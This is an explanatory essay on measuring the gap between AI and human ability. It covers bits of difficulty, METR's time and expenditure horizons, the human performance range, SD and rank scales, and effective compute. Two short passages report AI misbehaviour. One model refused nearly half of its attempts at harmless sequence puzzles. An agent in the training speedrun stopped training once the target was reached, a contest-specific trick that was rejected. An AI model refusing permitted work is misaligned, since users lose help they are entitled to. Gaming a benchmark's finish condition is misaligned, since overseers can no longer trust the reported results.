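One of the easier questions rotates through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include only four tastes, and without help Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after the fourth. Several of the models tested made the same mistake. Given the hint "5 basic tastes", Qwen3-14B correctly continued with "umami". The hint counted for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens of working for 10.2, a total of 41.8 bits.

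One of the hardest questions lists snooker balls in order, each with a number. The fourth ball is brown and worth 4 points. Multiplying 4 by 4 gives 16, and squaring 16 gives 256. The digits of 256 add up to 13, adding 4 makes 17, and reversing the digits gives 71, so the term is "brown 71". The rule also halves the result if it is even. Qwen3-14B could continue this sequence only when it was given the whole rule, which put the difficulty at 303 bits. Twelve models, most of them much stronger than Qwen3-14B, saw the first 60 terms and had three attempts each, and all 36 attempts were wrong.

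### What the twelve models scored

Each model had to give the next five terms without a mistake. Across the 51 questions, difficulty in bits had a correlation of −0.79 with the success rate, so harder questions did tend to defeat more models. The six strongest models had these average success rates:

| Difficulty | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0–50 bits | 98% |
| 50–100 bits | 67% |
| 100–150 bits | 65% |
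| 150–190 bits | 37% |
| Above 190 bits | 19% |

The correlation is good evidence that the examiner can predict which questions will be hard, but weaker evidence for Levin's formula in particular. Leaving out the running time only changed the correlation from −0.79 to −0.78, and simply counting the characters in a rule gave about −0.7.

A model's ability is again the point at which it has a 50% chance of success. This is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, and about 87 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5. For the ten models that also have an ECI score, the rankings by ability and by ECI had a correlation of 0.76. Refusals affected some results. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer in 100 of its 213 attempts, so Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused questions to another model.

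GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted chance of success falls below one in three at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380 bits. The test therefore has a range of about 190 bits left for measuring stronger models, even though the model that certified the questions is far weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. But only ten questions fall in this range. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 27% of its attempts at them and solved two of the ten on most attempts. With so few questions, its true rate of solving questions this hard could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The test also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose abilities may already extend into this range.

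### Is a bit the same size everywhere?

If bits of difficulty form a ratio scale, replacing Qwen3-14B with another examiner should multiply every model's ability by the same factor and leave zero where it is. Hernández-Orallo tried this with two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. For each pair of examiners, the abilities fell close to a straight line that passed within 7 bits of zero, close enough to be consistent with a shared zero. Abilities were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B. This result is better than any possible with an IQ test or the ECI, but it rests on only twelve models, two of which score close to zero with every examiner.

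The factor of 1.46 is harmless if a bit is just a unit, like a foot or a metre, but it is a problem if a bit is supposed to mean one doubling of the search, because a gap of 100 doublings measured with one examiner is 146 measured with another. The disagreement can be much larger for single questions. A sequence made from month names spelled backwards has a difficulty of 50 bits with Qwen3-14B as the examiner, 114 with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning. Qwen3-14B needed only the hint "Month names reversed", while the other two needed the full rule.

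The zero depends on the examiner too. A question scores close to 0 bits if the small model can continue the sequence unaided, even if a person would find it hard. Each measured difficulty is an upper limit, since an untried hint with fewer bits might also have worked.

The ratio between two models' capabilities can also be expressed in two very different ways on this scale. GPT-5.6 Sol's 160 bits are 1.8 times Claude Haiku 4.5's 87, but the 73-bit difference also represents a blind search about 10^22 times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't use anywhere near 10^22 times as much computing power. The length of a blind search is a poor measure of the work the model does, because it recognizes patterns from its training instead of trying every possible rule.

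No people took C-test ONE, so it can't yet measure a gap between AI and humans. Giving people the same 51 questions would make that possible, but only for the skill of continuing sequences.

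## Can the gap be stated in hours of human work or in dollars?

Hours and dollars both have a true zero and a fixed unit, so a ten-hour job is ten times as long as a one-hour job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built a measure based on each. Its time horizon measures a model by how long people need for the tasks the model can do. Its newer expenditure horizon is the budget above which hiring people brings better results than running an AI.

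### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR starts with self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate.

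Each model then attempts every task several times. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling S-curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, except that the difficulty of a task comes from a stopwatch instead of from the models' own results. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, which makes them even when t equals h. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

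p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. With p = 0.8, the bracket equals 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), and β is about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

| Success rate required | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
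|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The bottom row is only what the formula implies. According to a note by one of the measure's main authors at METR, measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

Compared with an eight-hour working day, Claude Opus 4.5 falls short by a factor of 1.7 at 50% reliability and 18 at 80%, so the choice of success rate alone changes the gap about tenfold. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a script the user can test in seconds, but according to the same note, some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

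A model can reliably succeed on some tasks of the same length as its 50% horizon and reliably fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The newest estimates

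The time horizon of the best models has grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

In November 2026, METR updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a figure credited to The Information, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold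 at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

This was faster than well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

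To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The January 2026 set had few such tasks for the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable with this set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's result as "at least 16 hours".

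The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR instead counted all failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The change made the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

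The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the trend is much better established than any one model's horizon. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

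Even with perfect timings, hours would be a ratio scale only for task length, not for AI ability, so a tenfold longer horizon wouldn't always represent the same amount of AI progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the AIs, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

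### What the time horizon leaves out

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can't reach a long horizon by repeating short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

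METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions, a definite test of success, and no need to know about earlier conversations or a company's existing code. The human times are therefore closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. AI systems performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Time horizons differ between kinds of work. In an earlier comparison, they were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at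 scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference between benchmarks and ordinary work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. He calculated 80% horizons for the companies' models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the ECI instead of measuring them, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. But even if the ratios were several times too high, the benchmark horizons would greatly overstate how long a job one can safely give an AI.

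Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double an AI's usefulness either. Suppose a programmer has to fix an AI's failures ten times a week, for half an hour each time. A better model fails only five times a week, but in more complicated ways, so each fix takes an hour. The programmer still spends five hours a week on fixes. To find out how much time AI saves, METR would need to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the results.

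### Would a fully general AI have an infinite horizon?

Someone who can carry out a week-long project can usually manage a month-long one by making a plan and correcting mistakes along the way. If an AI could do this as well as a professional, its success rate might never fall to 50%, however long the task. Its horizon would then be infinite. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so on this argument the horizon must eventually double faster and faster.

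If one doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. If each took 5% less time, they would take 80 months. A small change in the assumed speedup therefore changes the forecast a lot.

METR's author thinks the argument is good but says there is little data on how quickly the growth will speed up. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing the assumption about this speed-up can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. The doubling time has since become shorter, as it should if the argument is right, but a single switch to a faster exponential would have produced much the same data so far.

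The time horizon also can't measure how far an AI is ahead of people, only how far behind it is. An AI slightly better than professionals at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and so would an AI a thousand times better.

The meaning of very long horizons is unclear. Most work that takes months involves other people, but METR's original tasks included no exchanges with a person. It isn't settled whether an AI with a three-year horizon should be able to work for three years alone or with regular feedback from a manager.

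### How much money does it take to beat an AI?

The time horizon scores tasks only as pass or fail, and it doesn't fully specify how much an AI may spend on a task. In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon for optimization problems, where further improvement is always possible. It is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. In METR's results so far, agents do better below that budget and people do better above it.

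METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate from each entry's code how many hours the entry had taken, then raised those estimates because they were too low for the six improvements from the interviews. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

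Six AI models then worked as agents to improve on the record from March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300.

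At the price of human work, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%. METR estimates that all the human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 was worth about $250,000. Some of the agents' gains were of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speedup from Claude Opus 4.8 and half of the speedup from GPT-5.5. One of the rejected changes stopped the training as soon as the model first reached the target, a trick too specific to this contest.

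The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, a price ten times as high makes the horizon 120 times as long. METR's price could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since it is based largely on people's memories and leaves out most of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. The finding that the newer models made real but modest improvements is more reliable than the dollar figures.

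### Why agents win with small budgets and lose with large ones

According to METR, agents quickly find the easy improvements but can't find the harder ones, while people are slower but keep finding more. In the speedrun, the agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, while people more often changed the design of the model or the training system. A second run of the same agent doesn't double the gain, because it searches among the same easy improvements that the first run already found.

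Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and nothing after that, while people find 1% for every $2,500.

| Budget | Agent's improvement | People's improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 0.2% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| $25,000 | 1% | 10% |

The agent achieves five times as much as people do with a budget of $500, but people achieve ten times as much as the agent with $25,000. The expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same amount, is $2,500. A sensible buyer would switch from the agent to people after the first $500, having saved $2,000 on the first 1%. People and AI may also do better together than either does alone, but METR's test didn't measure this.

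The expenditure horizon works as a measure only as long as agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. If the agent in the example kept finding a 1% improvement for every $500, it would be ahead at every budget and never level with the person, so there would be no expenditure horizon. METR suggests comparing costs directly in that case. The same improvement would cost $500 from the agent and $2,500 from a person, so the agent would be five times as cost-effective. Unlike the time horizon, comparing costs can still measure the gap after AI has overtaken people, provided that people can do the job at all.

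### How much paid work can AI do?

The price of a job is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a task paid and how often its model succeeded. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the human professional did, and doesn't rely on price as a measure of difficulty.

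When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best success rate rose more than 16-fold in about a year, but it can rise only about 2.4-fold more before it reaches 100%.

The success rate is also different from the share of the cost that a client would save. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $50. If the client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only when it fails, the average cost is

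$20 + $50 + (chance of failure × $500)

At a 2.5% success rate this comes to about $558, so trying the AI would waste money. At 41.3% it comes to about $364, a saving of 27%. Trying the AI saves money once its success rate exceeds 14%, which the best agent passed between October 2025 and November 2026. If checking cost $200 instead of $50, trying the AI would lose money even at a 41.3% success rate.

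## How wide is the human range, and how are steps beyond it counted?

The human range is the distance, on a given scale, between weak or typical people and the best people. If it is narrow compared with the space above it, an AI that reaches the level of an ordinary person could soon surpass everyone. If it is wide, AI should spend a long time ahead of some people and behind others. The range can also serve as a unit for measuring how far an AI has gone beyond the best people.

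### A village idiot next to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, that the range of human intelligence is tiny. People deal only with other people, so their everyday scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's diagram starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts Einstein right beside the village idiot, and continues far to the right. He reasoned that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any differences between them are small adjustments to one design. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

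The diagram has no unit. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, asked whether Einstein was 20% smarter than the commenter, three times smarter or ten times smarter, since some scale would justify each answer. Another commenter, Anna Salamon, noted that the diagram could represent either the effort needed to design a mind or what the mind can accomplish. Two humans are obviously close together in design effort, because evolution needed far longer to get from apes to humans than to produce the differences among humans. It is less obvious that they are close together in what they can accomplish.

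Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters thought. He also distrusted accomplishments as a measure. Einstein would have achieved far less with the same brain if he had been locked in an asylum, and a scale such as "number of times this person invented general relativity" can make the gap arbitrarily large. Famous unsolved problems have a similar defect. The best people have already failed at them, so almost everyone else would score zero even if the range of ability were narrow.

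### The case for a wide range

Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument that the human range is tiny convincing, but he reconsidered it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If the range is tiny, he reasoned, AI might reach the level of an average person on January 1 and Einstein's level on January 2. But the researcher Katja Grace had found that computers usually took decades to get from mediocre to brilliant.

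Alexander considered several explanations. Perhaps human brains are so specialized for other things that they play chess very inefficiently, as a powerful computer does arithmetic inefficiently when it runs a calculator built out of blocks inside a video game. Some people would then be much better than others at using their brain's full capacity. Or perhaps machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and the average happens to fall within the human range, though he found it surprising that this would happen so often.

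Alexander's boldest suggestion was that the range really is wide. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, Einstein is further from the average person than the average person is from a mouse. Alexander invented these numbers, and real ones don't settle whether the range is wide. His closest substitute was the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio (5 times against 3) but smaller as a difference (2 units against 5).

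Elo ratings give chess a usable scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 points, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and Magnus Carlsen's record at 2882. The Elo formula gives Carlsen expected odds of about 160,000 to 1 over the beginner. The average player is about twice as far from Carlsen as from the beginner. If perfect play is worth about 3600 points, as an estimate cited by Felten suggests, the human range covers three-quarters of the distance from a beginner to perfect play, so Hofstadter's drawing is the better one, at least for chess.

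This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's point about brains. Carlsen has had far more practice than a beginner, so similar brains could still produce very different levels of skill. No one knows whether the limit of skill in physics or engineering is as close to the best people as it is in chess.

### How long machines took

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts dated the start and end of the crossing in several games. Their figures for chess, for checkers in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and for Go, from Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, are:

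| Game | AI at beginner level | AI level with or above the best person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |

The early dates are rough. The chess figure comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find, and the checkers figure rests partly on reports that a 1956 demonstration impressed IBM's shareholders. The end dates also involve some judgment. For chess, AI Impacts used the later date when a program's rating passed the highest human rating, rather than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The uncertainty in the dates is too small to reduce these decades to days.

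Computers improved only slightly faster at chess after passing the best human player. They gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. Progress in Go was less steady. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Someone who watched only the top of the human range would have seen a sudden jump.

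AI crossed the human range faster on other tasks. AI Impacts reports that AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, and three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's level at recognizing images. On the technical benchmarks that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used, AI went from the level of average people to that of domain experts in about three years.

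Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. Separately, he claimed in his essay that there is a great deal of room above Einstein, and the histories of board games are poor evidence on that.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

One of the fastest recent crossings was on a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can take a few different actions. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must work out both by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

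The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle person as the baseline. The AI's score is

level score = (baseline actions / AI's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the baseline, so any completed level earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total.

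Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.5%. It could have earned this by matching people on the first level of one game in every 13 and finishing nothing else. The score therefore means that the AI made almost no progress in the games, not that people were 200 times better at them.

Part of the problem was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on.

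ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Whether this model has matched people therefore depends on which setup one considers the fair test.

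The crossing was also shorter than the ones in chess and Go, because a score of 100% requires only about as few actions as a typical successful player from the public takes, rather than a champion. The equivalent in chess would be going from barely knowing the rules to beating an average club member. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, but scores are capped, so the benchmark can't measure how far above the best players it might be.

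### Why crossing time doesn't measure width

The time to cross a range is its width divided by the speed of progress:

crossing time = width / speed

AI systems can cross the human range quickly because the range is narrow or because a great deal of effort went into crossing it. The speed of progress depends on how many people work on the problem, how much computing power they have and whether they find a better method. A range that takes 50 years to cross at one speed takes five years at ten times that speed.

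The ARC tests show how much the effort put into a benchmark can change. The first version, from 2019, had puzzles that took people about 30 seconds each. A 2020 competition offered $20,000 in prizes, and the winner solved about 20%. By 2024 the prizes exceeded $1 million, and the best entry reached 53.5%. The second version, from March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes. The winning score in its competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The second version was meant to be harder for AI than the first, but AI needed less time to master it. Developers may have concentrated on this kind of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* describes signs that leading models had been trained on large amounts of material from the first two versions, deliberately or not.

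The contrast is even larger in Go. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt examined the learning curve of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself by playing. One version went from roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to above the best in about 25 hours of training. Greenblatt warns that timings within a single training run can make progress look faster than it is. They also leave out the decades of research that made the run possible. Still, the time taken to get from one level of play to the other doesn't change the size of the gap between them.

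The recorded cases aren't a fair sample either. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that people hold contests with machines only where both have a chance, so nobody timed how long computers took to overtake people at filling in spreadsheets. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that tried to time more skills, found that researchers had compared some programs only with experts, so it's unknown when those programs entered the human range.

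### The best of ten Earths

Once an AI has passed the best person, there is nobody left to compare it with. Greenblatt's essay extends the comparison by using rank. Each tenfold improvement in rank counts as one step, such as moving from 1,000th-best software engineer to 100th, or from 10th to first. The best engineer from ten Earths would be one step beyond the best on ours, and the best from 100 Earths would be two steps beyond.

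The other unit is the SD. Suppose that a profession has two million members and that their ability follows a bell curve:

| Ability above the median | Position | How much rarer than one SD lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 1,000,000th | – |
| 1 SD | About 320,000th | 3 times |
| 2 SD | About 45,000th | 7 times |
| 3 SD | 2,700th | 17 times |
| 4 SD | 63rd | 43 times |
| 5 SD | Just above the best person | 110 times |
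| 6 SD | Best of 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 SD | Best of 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

Each extra SD is a bigger jump in rank than the one before. Going from the median to first place takes six tenfold steps in rank, or 4.9 SDs. Another six steps lead to the best of a million Earths but add only 2.2 SDs. Adding a second 5 SDs instead would lead to the best of about 66 million billion Earths. An AI that improves by a constant number of SDs each year and one that improves by a constant factor in rank may progress similarly near the top of the profession, but their progress soon differs widely beyond it.

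Greenblatt thinks that rank may describe progress better around the level of the best people, but that it makes progress beyond them look too slow. He again uses Go as his example. He expects that the best Go program that developers could build now would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, a lead that should have taken much longer by his rank model. He therefore prefers SDs for measuring performance beyond the human range, and uses them to estimate how much extra computing power improves capability.

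### The gap between the typical and the best professional

People who have worked in a field often have a sense of the gap between a typical colleague and the best one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this gap to define superintelligence. It calls an AI superintelligent if the AI's lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

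Forecasters can also use the gap between a company's median researcher and its best few to project from past progress. Suppose an AI took two years to cross that gap. If it then made as much progress as would have taken five years at the same pace, it would be 2.5 gaps beyond the best few.

The width of the human range depends on which people are included. In Greenblatt's example, the median researcher at an AI company is 1.5 standard deviations (SDs) above the median of a field of two million people, and the company's best few researchers are 4.5 SDs above it. The company's best few are therefore 3 SDs above its median, while the best person in the field is about 5 SDs above the field's median.

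"Twice the gap" also needs a scale. For the profession of two million, doubling the gap in SDs puts a superintelligence about 15 SDs above the median. Doubling it in tenfold steps of rank puts the superintelligence level with the best professional from a trillion Earths, less than 9 SDs above the median. In chess, the gap between a 2200-rated professional and Carlsen is 682 Elo points, and the best program of 2020, rated 3558, was almost exactly that far above him. A program two gaps above Carlsen would need a rating of about 4250. If perfect play would rate only 3600, no program could reach 4250, and chess would have to be one of the definition's exceptions.

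### Beyond any possible person

Greenblatt guesses that human variation stops at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median of a profession, because brains have physical limits. He still considers an AI at 11 SDs. On a bell curve, a person at that level would be the best in the profession across about 3 × 10^21 imaginary Earths, but if his guess is right, no number of Earths would contain such a person. The 11 SDs would then no longer correspond to a rank among humans and would instead be an extrapolation of whatever makes some people better than others.

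The calculated rarity of a score far above average depends on the assumed curve, which nobody can check that far out. The logistic distribution is also bell-shaped but has slightly thicker tails than the usual bell curve. With the same average and SD, it puts one person in 39 above 2 SDs, compared with one in 44 on the usual curve. A few hundred test results would hardly be enough to tell the two apart. At 11 SDs, the usual curve gives one person in 5 × 10^27, while the logistic curve gives one in 460 million, or about 17 people alive today.

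On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander discusses a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence. Alexander gives this as an IQ of about 1,000, though at 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600. He compares the idea to a nutritional supplement that makes someone five light years tall. No test result shows what a person with either score could do.

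An AI also doesn't have to improve in the same ways that people differ. Greenblatt expects that AI may be radically superhuman at some parts of a job by the time it matches the best people at the whole job. A figure such as "6 SDs above the best researcher" would then average very different leads, some perhaps enormous and others close to zero.

Where machines can compete with each other, we can measure the gap between them from their results, without comparing them to hypothetical people. Grace notes that the version of AlphaGo that beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 lost 89 of 100 games to a version that its developers presented that October. Those are odds of about 8 to 1, or some 360 Elo points. The comparison doesn't depend on the shape of the human distribution, but it assumes that a program that beats the older version would have a similar advantage over people.

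## How much capability does ten times more compute buy?

Unlike test scores, compute has a true zero and a fixed unit, the FLOP, which is a single arithmetic operation. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses exactly ten times as much compute as one of 10^24. If researchers knew how much ability a tenfold increase adds, they could convert gaps in ability into gaps in compute and back. That amount is hard to estimate, partly because developers improve their software at the same time as they buy more chips.

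### Turning better software into compute

Suppose a developer needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP last year to train a model to a certain level, and needs only 3 × 10^24 this year because its training methods and data have improved. Each FLOP now does the work of three old ones. Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

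If the developer also trains with five times as much actual compute, its effective compute grows 15-fold, or by about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has grown two- to sixfold. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of 10 to 30 times a year, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts tenfold growth at the lower end of published estimates.

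The efficiency gain is especially uncertain. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found estimates for the early, most compute-intensive stage of training with error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess for all of training was 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

One way to estimate gains in compute efficiency is to find models that reach the same score with less compute over time and fit a line through them. There are few such models, so the estimate can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

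The other way is to fit a statistical model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on its scale. Converting this to compute requires knowing how many units a tenfold increase in compute adds. If it adds 0.4 units, a year of software progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.3/0.4), or 5.6. If it adds 0.2 units, the same progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 32. Halving the gain from compute squares this multiplier, so the estimates of software progress and of the gain from compute can't be more certain than each other.

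### How much of the gain is really better algorithms?

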